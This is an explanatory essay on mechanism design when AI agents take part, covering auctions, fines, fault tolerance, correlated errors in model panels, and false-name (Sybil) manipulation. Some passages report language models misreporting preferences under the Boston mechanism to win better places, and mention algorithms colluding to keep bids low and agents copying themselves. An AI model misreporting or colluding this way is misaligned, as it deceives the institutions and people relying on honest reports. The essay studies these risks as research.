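Payments can separate participants who gain different amounts from an outcome, but not those who gain the same amount for different reasons. The captain's survey might find many fish over rocks or fewer fish over sand, with the licence worth 60 to him either way. The difference may matter a great deal to a rival with delicate nets, and so to who should get the licence, but the captain will report whichever finding gets him the better deal. The earlier licence auction avoided this problem because each survey produced a single number.

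### What bidders are assumed to want

A strategy-proof auction makes truthful bidding optimal only for bidders who want the item and dislike paying for it. A bidding program that earns a reward for each auction it wins, whatever the price, has no value to report and will bid as high as it can. A captain who values the item at 0.8 but has only 0.6 to spend cannot safely bid 0.8. The guarantee also covers only bidders who act alone under one name, so it fails if one participant bids under several names or if learning algorithms settle into keeping bids low together.

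With AI agents, it may be unclear whose value a truthful bid reports. Hadfield and Koh note that developers cannot be sure what goals training has produced, and that recent work disputes whether language models have stable preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem about the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, which extend the second-price idea to other decisions. According to the theorem, if agents' preferences depend on their prompts, then under any payment scheme some set of prompts makes truthful reporting no longer a dominant strategy for at least one agent. This seems too strong, because the usual proof applies to whatever valuation an agent has when it bids. The practical problem is that an agent may value the berth at 0.8 under one prompt and 0.5 under another. Both bids count as truthful in the auction, but at most one matches what the berth is worth to the owner.

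### Hume's knaves and Bowles's reply

In an essay of 1741, David Hume endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a system of government should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. He thought this was false as a description of people, but he argued that honour restrains large groups less than individuals, because members of a group can count on their own side's approval. The maxim is attractive when newcomers may arrive, because a designer whose rule works for knaves does not have to judge anyone's character. The harbour's fine follows this maxim, since the condition g ≤ qF assumes that every captain cares only about profit.

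The economist Samuel Bowles objects that a rule designed for knaves can make people behave more like knaves. His best-known example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A common interpretation is that parents had felt obliged to the teachers, but after the fine came to see lateness as something they could buy.

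The fishery's condition can include this effect. Let m be the amount a captain would give up to avoid being a cheat. He complies if

g ≤ qF + m.

With g = 100 and m = 110, he complies without any fine. The authority then introduces a fine with an expected cost of 60, and he starts to think of it as the price of extra fish, so m falls to 20. The fine and m now add up to only 80, so he cheats. An expected fine of 120 would have deterred him even with m at zero. Bowles's objection therefore applies most strongly to fines that are too small to deter anyone on their own.

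A large fine does not fully solve the problem, however. Where the warden relies on tip-offs, the crews report cheats without being paid, and q falls for everyone if the crews lose their goodwill. An authority facing a new company with m = 0 has to raise the expected fine above 100, but may lose some of these volunteers by doing so.

Bowles thinks designers can still use incentives. In his view, the message that accompanies a penalty affects whether people see it as a price or as a reminder of a duty. His example is Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic bags, which followed a publicity campaign about litter and cut bag use by more than 90 per cent within weeks. This evidence is about people and gives little guidance on newcomers that are companies or software.

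### Whether participants understand the rule

A dominant strategy helps only people who recognise it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws on an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li in which about half of the people in second-price auctions played the dominant strategy and about 40 per cent bid too much.

Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that wherever a participant could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A sealed second-price auction fails this test. For a captain with a value of 0.8, the worst result of bidding 0.8 is zero profit, while the best result of bidding 0.9 is winning for almost nothing. He has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid to see that 0.8 is the right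 one.

An ascending clock auction passes the test. The price rises in steps, and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder remaining pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. At a price of 0.5, the captain gets nothing if he leaves, and he cannot lose anything by staying until 0.8. Shah and colleagues reconstructed bids from published experiments and estimate that people deviate from truthful bidding by an average of 9.3 per cent with sealed bids, 5.8 per cent with a clock, and 3.5 per cent with a clock that also shows when others leave.

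The clock may help for a different reason than the one Li gave. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested its features separately and found that bidding improved when people could see the clock and when they could see others leave, but deciding step by step had no significant effect of its own. The stricter standard also rules out useful procedures such as deferred acceptance, in which students rank schools, each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students, but Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that for some school priorities no obviously strategy-proof version exists.

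### Language models under strategy-proof rules

Researchers can now test these ideas on language models, which Li did not have in mind as participants. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran auctions with three bidders whose values lay between $0 and $49. They chose models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes. The same models ranked four schools under deferred acceptance.

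| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed second-price | Average bid minus value, clock | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% |

All four models underbid on average with sealed bids, whereas people tend to overbid. Their most common written plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which would make sense in a first-price auction. Every model bid closer to its value in the clock auction. Bidding skill did not carry over to ranking schools, since GPT-4o ranked them most accurately but was the second-worst bidder.

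Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Under the standard description, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by only 3 cents on average. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while both GPT-5 models kept bidding their true values. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, which with three bidders means bidding a third below value, or about $8 below on average.

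If all three bidders made that mistake, the item would still go to the one who valued it most, but the seller would lose a third of the price. If only one did, the item could go to the wrong bidder, as happened with the berth. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) illustrates how much two models can differ under the same strategy-proof rule. The winning bid exactly equalled the bidder's true value in 30 of 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, although the right bidder won every time. The experiment is small, and the true value appears to have been 90 in every run, so the thirty runs are close to repeats of a single test.

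Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, running each setting 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes chances to gain by lying easiest to spot. Under deferred acceptance, the models ranked honestly 95 per cent of the time on two sets of preferences where people had done so about 55 per cent of the time. When applicants chose in random order, honesty reached 99 to 100 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in earlier experiments with people.

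Strategy-proofness did not always predict honesty. In top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools, and honest ranking is again the dominant strategy. Gemini's rate of honest ranking there was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. It was honest more often under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof, while GPT-5.2 was honest more often under top trading cycles. Averaged over the settings, agents also told the truth about 4 percentage points less often when the prompt called them job seekers rather than students, although the rules and preferences were identical.

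The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final at once, so an applicant can do better by not ranking a popular school first, even if it is their favorite. The models often misreported their preferences under this rule, and those that did frequently got better places. Most agents may use a loophole that few parents would find. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for such agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets for people.

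The models sometimes named a mechanism or its dominant strategy without any hint in the prompt, so part of their honesty may come from recognising a textbook case. Claude Sonnet 5's failure fits this explanation, since an unfamiliar description led it to the wrong textbook case. Maskin and Sjostrom had already suggested that how the planner explains a mechanism to participants may be an important part of its design. When Zhu and colleagues briefly told the four older models that rejections only redirect an application, ranking errors fell from 4.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A similar statement for auctions, that a bid determines whether one wins and not what one pays, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. The auction result is less secure because it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after correction for all twenty prompts they tried.

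Asking the models to predict what rivals would do raised their average bidding error from $3.16 to $3.93, although those predictions are irrelevant when a dominant strategy exists. The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. None of the 600 plans written after the helpful auction statement repeated its point. Prompting the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent, but left the bids about as far from value as before. An auctioneer who admits bidding software based on how well it explains the rules could therefore turn away truthful bidders and let in ones that misbid. The auctioneer would learn more from a few trial auctions under several wordings of the rule.

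## Participants who malfunction, and groups that make the same mistake

No admission test will keep out every participant who misreads a rule, crashes or acts on a motive that nobody guessed. A designer therefore has to ask how many such participants an institution can have before it fails everyone else. Even one can be too many, including in institutions where no person or group could gain by breaking the rules.

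Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which n agents are at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, and no coalition of any size gains by leaving, because its members would get 1 each instead of 2. But if one agent leaves because of a software fault, a misunderstanding or spite, everyone else's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

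Members who foresee this may leave first. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving for no good reason, independently of the rest. Someone who stays gets 2 only if none of the others leaves, so in a group of n, staying is worth 2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ on average. This is 1.83 in a group of ten but just under 1 in a group of 70, where a sensible member leaves. The larger group fails even though its members are as reliable as those of the smaller one.

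Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium, and nobody can disrupt it, because a leaver gets 1 whatever the others do. Under these rules, the group can have either a payoff of 2 each, which is lost if anyone leaves, or a guaranteed payoff of 1 each. A designer who can change the rules could let those who remain make a deal without the leaver.

### Resilience and immunity

The example shows the difference between two properties. A combination of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate so that all its members gain. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. Staying at the table is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune.

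In 2006 Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern combined resistance to coalitions with tolerance of faulty players. An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune, meaning that arbitrary behavior by up to t players does not hurt the others, and if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, even with the help of t others who may do anything. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0. Halpern notes that when k or t is larger, a game may have no robust equilibrium.

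Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, prefer to think of the t players as rational people whose preferences nobody else knows. So the captain whom a rival port pays to ruin the stock and the boat with faulty scales both count towards t. When one player controls the others, for instance by hijacking their computers, they also use a stricter version of resilience in which no member of the coalition may gain.

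Some institutions with many participants tolerate faulty ones better than bargaining does. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) cites a result by Gradwohl and Reingold that, in large games, an honest player's equilibrium payoff barely changes as long as the number of faulty players is below a threshold.

### The right outcome despite faults

Immunity protects payoffs, but a planner may care more about whether the rules still produce the right outcome. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, assumed that up to t players (k in his notation) might do anything, and that neither the planner nor the other players know which players are faulty or how many there are. Faulty players may be confused or malicious, or they may want something the rules do not offer. His example of the last kind is the Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon, in which Arab citizens who preferred Barak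 stayed home to punish him.

Fault-tolerant implementation has two requirements. First, each player's equilibrium strategy must be a best reply no matter what up to t other players do, as long as the rest follow their equilibrium strategies, and these equilibria must produce exactly the outcomes the planner wants. Second, the outcome must still be one the planner wants when any t players depart from the equilibrium. The second-price auction for the berth meets the first requirement but not the second, because a single reckless overbid can give the berth to the wrong bidder.

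Eliaz proved that a planner can meet both demands if there are at least three players, if

t < n/2 − 1,

and if the planner's goal satisfies two conditions. Tolerating one faulty player thus takes five players, and tolerating two takes seven. The first condition, no veto power, is that an outcome counts as right whenever at least n − 1 players rank it top. The second, which Eliaz calls monotonicity, concerns an outcome c that is right under one set of preferences and wrong under another. There must be some alternative b and a group of at least t + 1 players who all ranked c at least as high as b before, at least one of whom now prefers b. The goal "choose anything that somebody ranks first" fails this test for t = 1. If only one player ranked c above b and he changes his mind, c stops being right on the word of one person, who may be the faulty one.

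His rules are easiest to follow with five captains, one of whom may be faulty. Each captain reports everybody's preferences and proposes an outcome that is right for those preferences. If at least four make the same report, their proposal stands. If only three agree, the other two can overrule them by jointly proposing an alternative that neither of the two prefers to the three's proposal, according to the three's report. At least one of the two is not faulty, and he would have no reason to back such an alternative unless the three had misreported his preferences. Each captain also names a number, and in any other split, whoever named the highest picks the outcome, which keeps such disagreements from becoming stable.

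The scheme is demanding because participants must know one another's preferences and agree on the limit t. Its rules may also have ordinary Nash equilibria with wrong outcomes. Eliaz argues that players are unlikely to settle on these equilibria, because each player would have to guess what the others believe about the faulty players, but he acknowledges this argument is open to criticism.

### Three parties and one liar

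Eliaz's captains all report to a planner whom they trust to add up the reports. Without such a mediator, they can rely only on what they tell each other. Engineers used to assume that three computers exchanging messages could tolerate a fault in one of them. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that they cannot if the faulty computer sends different messages to the other two. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease) later described the same problem in terms of generals, some of whom are traitors, and engineers now call arbitrary faults "Byzantine".

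Captain A radios captains B and C separately in the harbour, ordering the fleet to sail or stay. Honest captains must all do the same thing, and if A is honest, they must do what A ordered. B and C can check with each other, but one of the three may be lying.

| Who is lying | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Sail | Sail | Stay |
| A | Sail | Stay | Stay |

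Whether the liar is A or C, B hears "sail" from A and "stay" from C, so he must act the same way in both cases. If C is the liar, B must sail, because A is honest and ordered it. B must therefore also sail if A is the liar. But in that case C has heard "stay" from A and "sail" from B, so by the same reasoning he must stay, and the two honest captains act differently. Further rounds of messages do not help, because the liar can keep both cases looking alike to B.

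Adding a fourth captain, D, solves the problem. A radios the other three, each of them tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If A honestly says "sail" and D lies, B and C each hear "sail" from A and from each other, so both sail whatever D says. If A lies, then B, C and D are honest and relay accurately, so all three have the same three versions and reach the same decision, whatever A told each of them.

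In general, a group needs at least 3t + 1 participants to tolerate t liars, so more than two-thirds must be honest. This limit depends on a liar being able to tell different people different things without leaving proof. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, C cannot invent an order from A, and three captains are enough to tolerate one liar. A notice board that everyone can read would also work, since A could then post only one order.

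Abraham and colleagues worked out how many participants it takes to replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves and still have a (k,t)-robust equilibrium. The last column of the table gives the minimum number when k and t are both 1.

| What the participants have | Participants needed | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | More than 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a joint punishment that hurts everyone | More than 2k + 3t | 6 |
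| A channel that everyone hears | More than 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | More than k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted register of signatures | More than k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows the replacement is approximate, because a deviator may still gain a very small amount. In groups smaller than these sizes, some equilibria cannot be achieved, but others may be. The register of signatures reduces the required number of participants the most, but everyone then has to trust the register instead of the mediator.

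### Safety in numbers needs separate errors

All of these bounds assume that at most t participants are faulty. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty participants, even if they lie. If each has a 5 per cent chance of malfunctioning, independently of the rest, the chance that four or more malfunction is about one in a thousand. If all ten run the same software and a fault in it affects them all, that chance rises to one in twenty, the same as for a single participant, so the extra participants add no protection.

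Voting depends on independence in the same way. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, considers an odd number n of voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and they err independently. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. P rises towards 1 as voters join. Five voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right majority 83.7 per cent of the time. If two of them are copies of one model, and so always vote alike, the figure falls to 78.4 per cent. If three are copies, they are the majority, the other two votes never matter, and the group is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than any one member.

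Most voters are neither copies nor strangers. Statisticians summarise the cases in between by an effective number of independent voters,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. However large n grows, this number stays below 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1 a thousand voters count for about ten.

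How often the majority is right depends on why the voters' errors coincide, so it cannot be worked out from the effective number alone. Suppose 80 per cent of questions are ordinary, and each voter gets those right 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are traps, which each voter gets right only 30 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right 70 per cent of the time overall. The majority of five such voters is right 78.6 per cent of the time, and the majority of ten thousand would be right at most 80 per cent of the time, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong about a trap. If each voter were more likely to be right than wrong on every question, adding voters would eventually make the majority right almost all the time, even with some correlation between their errors.

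### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would also attract people. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

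Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against about 94 per cent for independent judges with the same error rates. People share errors too, but considerably fewer. Across the three data sets, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and the corresponding figures for people were 4.0 to 5.8.

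Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general test, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers also combined six leading models with five small ones whose weights are public.

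| Panel and test | Effective votes | Average member right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, general test | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Eleven mixed models, general test | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |
| Three leading models, safety test | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Eleven mixed models, safety test | 3.1 | 67% | 71.3% |

Three independent judges who are each right 92 per cent of the time would be right 98 per cent of the time by majority vote, so the three leading models lost most of the benefit of voting. Adding weaker models that made different mistakes helped on the safety test, where the leading models were not much better than the rest. On the general test, adding them introduced more errors than it corrected.

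A panel can do worse than one of its members. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key. Kohli found that established methods of weighting a panel's votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when he gave them the correct answers.

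### Juries, peer review and markets

A jury of humans can also have this problem. If three of the five members of a fisheries tribunal ask the same assistant about a case and follow its advice, they vote like three copies of one model. Requiring unanimity helps less when members tend to make the same mistakes. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

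A tribunal can find out how often its advisers make the same mistakes by testing them on old cases whose answers it trusts, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for panels of models. It can also give the advisers different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to identify speakers in recordings of council meetings, each time with different material. The majority answer was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

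In peer review, the reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the author. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that journals for AI researchers choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, collect their assessments before they see one another's, and record which model wrote what. Collecting assessments separately stops reviewers from copying each other, but not from making the same mistakes independently. Using different families may not help much either, since Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). An editor would probably gain more from a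 reviewer who reruns the analysis or checks the data than from a third model reading the same manuscript.

Employers who screen applicants with language models may all turn away the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If twenty firms ranked at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, and accurate firms would also agree to reject those applicants. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that similar rankings can benefit applicants on average, because firms compete for the same people and those with several offers can choose. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way.

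Hadfield and Koh note that errors by AI agents buying on people's behalf need not distort prices if the market is large and the errors are independent and average zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a crate of fish by about 10. If their errors are independent, the average of their valuations is off by about 0.1. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about 5, and adding more buyers of the same kind will not reduce that error.

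The correlation in real markets may be higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The true gap may be smaller, because the people answered different questions and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, a trader who consults all three models and finds that they agree learns little more than he would from consulting one.

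## Participants who can appear under many names

Suppose eight captains agree by radio whether the fleet will sail, and one of them is a liar who uses four call signs. The others count eleven captains, enough to tolerate three liars, but the liar controls four of the eleven. *The Sybil Attack*, published in 2002 by the computer scientist Douceur, gave this move its name. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several to gain more influence than the system's designers intended.

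Rules that divide things equally have the same weakness. If ten boats share 100 tonnes equally, each may land 10. A captain who registers a second boat that exists only on paper gets two of eleven shares, or 18.2 tonnes, and everyone else drops to 9.1. The total is still 100 tonnes, so the stock is safe, but the other nine captains now have a reason to register paper boats too.

### One bidder under two names

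The benefit of a second name is less obvious in an auction, where extra bids normally push the price up. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied auctions that sell several goods at once and let bidders name a price for a combination. They call a bid under a fictitious name a false-name bid. Such bidding is a narrow kind of collusion, but it is easier to arrange than the usual kind because the bidder needs a second e-mail address rather than a partner.

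The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules are strategy-proof for such sales if everyone bids under one name. The auctioneer first finds the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays for the loss that his presence causes the other bidders:

payment = (best total the others could have had without him) − (total the others get now).

With a single good, this is the second-highest bid.

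Suppose the harbour authority auctions a berth and a place in the cold store. A fish-processing company values the pair at 10 and a captain values it at 8, and neither has any use for only one of them. If both bid honestly, the company wins and pays 8, the value the captain loses because the company took part.

Now the captain bids under two names, offering 9 for the berth under one and 9 for the cold store under the other. The two bids total 18, which beats the company's 10. Without the first bid, the auctioneer would have given the company both goods, for a total of 10. With it, the only other winning bid is the second name's 9, so the captain pays 10 − 9 = 1 under the first name. He pays 1 under the second by the same calculation. The captain gets a pair worth 8 to him for 2, the authority's revenue falls from 8 to 2, and the goods go to the bidder who values them less.

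Higher false bids make the pair even cheaper. If the captain bids 10 under each name, he pays nothing. He takes a risk, because if the company had valued the pair at 16, two bids of 9 would still have won, but he would have paid 7 under each name. Posing as two bidders is therefore not a dominant strategy, but he needs only a rough idea of what the company will offer to profit from it.

The trick works because the company wants both goods or neither. If it valued each good at 5 and the pair at 10, each false name would have to pay 5, and the captain would spend 10 on a pair worth 8 to him. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves more generally that, under these rules, a bidder cannot gain from false names if, in the other bidders' combined valuation, an extra good never adds more to a large set than to a small one. But *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name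 Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out that people often hold combined auctions because the goods are worth more together.

Conitzer and Yokoo also describe a version in which one of the names never pays. The company offers 100 for the pair, a second captain offers 40 for the berth, and the cheat wants only the cold store, which is worth 20 to him. He bids 100 for the berth under one name and 60 for the cold store under another. Both names win. The first owes 40 and the second owes nothing, so he abandons the first name and the berth and keeps the cold store for free. A deposit of 20 per name, which winners forfeit if they fail to pay, would take away his profit.

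### What protection against false names costs

An auction is false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under a single name is a dominant strategy. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of several goods always gives the goods to the bidders who value them most.

The harbour example illustrates their argument. Suppose the company again offers 10 for the pair, while one captain wants only the berth and another only the cold store, each valuing it at 9. The two captains should win. The first should still win if his value were just above 1, since that plus the second captain's 9 beats 10, so rules that make truthful bidding optimal cannot charge him more than about 1. The same limit applies to the second captain. A single bidder who values each good at 9 could pose as those two captains, so the rules cannot charge him more than about 2 for the pair. But then a bidder who values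 each good at only 4, and should lose to the company, can claim to value each at 9 and get both for about 2. He gains by lying, so the rules are not strategy-proof.

The simplest false-name-proof rule sells everything as one lot in a second-price auction. This gives the right result when only the company and the first captain are bidding for the pair. But if there are two captains who each want one good and value it at 9, the company wins the lot, which it values at 10, even though the goods would be worth 18 in total to the captains. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, no false-name-proof auction that meets certain conditions does much better than this in the worst case.

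False names do more damage to voting. Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, but anyone who can vote often enough can decide the result. The best false-name-proof alternative is, in a sense, a unanimity rule. An option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise a coin toss decides. A voter who disagrees with everyone else can force the coin toss with one vote, and further votes under other names have no effect. But if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time.

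### Votes by head and votes by stake

Voting by stake avoids the problem because a stake does not grow when its owner splits it up. Suppose the fleet votes on a new rule, and one company holds 55 of the 100 tonnes of quota while nine captains hold 5 tonnes each.

| Voting rule | Company under one name | Company under ten names |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per name | 1 of 10 votes | 10 of 19 votes |
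| One vote per tonne | 55 of 100 votes | 55 of 100 votes |

When votes are allocated by stake, the company gains nothing by inventing names, because its votes total 55 however it divides its quota. But those 55 votes let it decide every result alone, so the captains would prefer one vote per name with reliable identity checks.

A compromise that gives larger holders more votes, but fewer per tonne, brings the problem back. If votes equal the square root of a holding, the company has 7.4 votes under one name against the captains' combined 20.1. If it divides its quota among 55 names with a tonne each, it has 55 votes. In general, holders can gain votes by splitting their stakes if votes grow more slowly than the stake, and by pooling them if votes grow faster. Votes must be exactly proportional to the stake to remove both incentives.

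Computer networks can end up with something close to voting by stake even if their designers didn't intend it. Some networks make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes computing power, which is meant to stop anyone from faking many identities. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so, as Douceur showed, someone with twelve times that machine's resources can present twelve identities.

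### What a copy of an AI agent counts as

A boat that exists only on paper catches no fish, but a copy of an AI agent can do as much work as the original, so it is harder to say whether the copy is a false name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a digital assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the household is then dealing with one agent or eighteen.

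*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) treats this as a choice for an institution's designer and simulates three options. In the simulation, sixteen route-planning providers, plus an exact copy of each one's planner, served eight customers. The customers posted 64 tasks with the payment set aside in advance, and the tasks competed for four computing slots.

| The copy is | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
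|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Extra capacity of the original | The original owner | A temporary worker with no account | The original owner | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| An heir of the original | The copy | The original and its heirs jointly | Whichever of them does the task | 40, of which 16 are heirs |

The heirs took over the original's standing commitment but not its money or its later history. All three versions matched tasks to planners in the same way, found the same routes and finished at the same times, differing only in ownership, duties and payments.

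The simulation shows that software can carry out each of the three arrangements, but not how well they work. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for an unfulfilled joint duty. The original providers started with empty accounts, so it made no difference that heirs inherit no money. Each version had sixteen copies from the outset, so the simulation does not show how many an owner would make if copies brought an advantage. Gurney and Morstatter state that nothing in the simulation bears on efficiency, incentives, equilibrium or realism.

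The options would differ most in the incentives they create. Suppose ten agents have separate owners and one vote each. If one owner makes nine copies of his agent and each counts as a new participant, he has ten of nineteen votes. If the copies count as extra capacity, he still has one of ten. If they count as heirs, the designer must still decide whether each heir gets a vote or they share one, as they share a duty.

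The right way to count participants also depends on the purpose of the count. A rule that divides fish or money should count owners, because two captains who use copies of one agent each still have a claim. When a rule pools judgements, those two agents may be worth little more than one vote because they will tend to make the same mistakes, even though neither captain has cheated. Dividing the fish requires only what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human. They distinguish this from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents into lasting units with stable goals.

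### A registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. It is meant to let agents with no previous dealings decide whether to trust each other. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

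| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

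Even a list of names that nobody can alter doesn't show that the names belong to different participants. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the agents. The standard forbids an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but this does little when the owner can open another account for next to nothing. The flags are inferred from coordinated behaviour, so some may be wrong, but the low cost of a fake review is a problem regardless of how many there are.

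### Raising the price of a name

One fix is to make each additional name cost more than it brings in. In the berth auction, the captain made 6 by bidding under two names and could have made 8 with higher bids, so a charge of more than 8 for the second name would have stopped him. But the auctioneer can't tell which names are second names, so everyone has to pay the charge, including an honest bidder who expects a profit of 3.

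A voting rule can deter false names that cost much less if a single vote never changes an option's chance of winning by much. Under majority rule, one vote can raise that chance from a half to certainty when the options are tied. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule under which each vote of lead raises it by only 5 percentage points, so that a lead of ten makes victory certain. Nobody gains from using a false name that costs more than 5 per cent of what winning is worth to them. In a large electorate the lead will rarely be under ten, so the result is nearly always the same as under majority rule.

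The 5 per cent depends, however, on how much the voter has at stake. If each name costs 50 and a company stands to gain 1,000,000 from the vote, each vote of lead can add only 0.005 percentage points to an option's chance of winning, and the option needs a lead of 10,000 to be sure of winning. So the newcomer with the most to gain determines how close the rule can come to majority voting.

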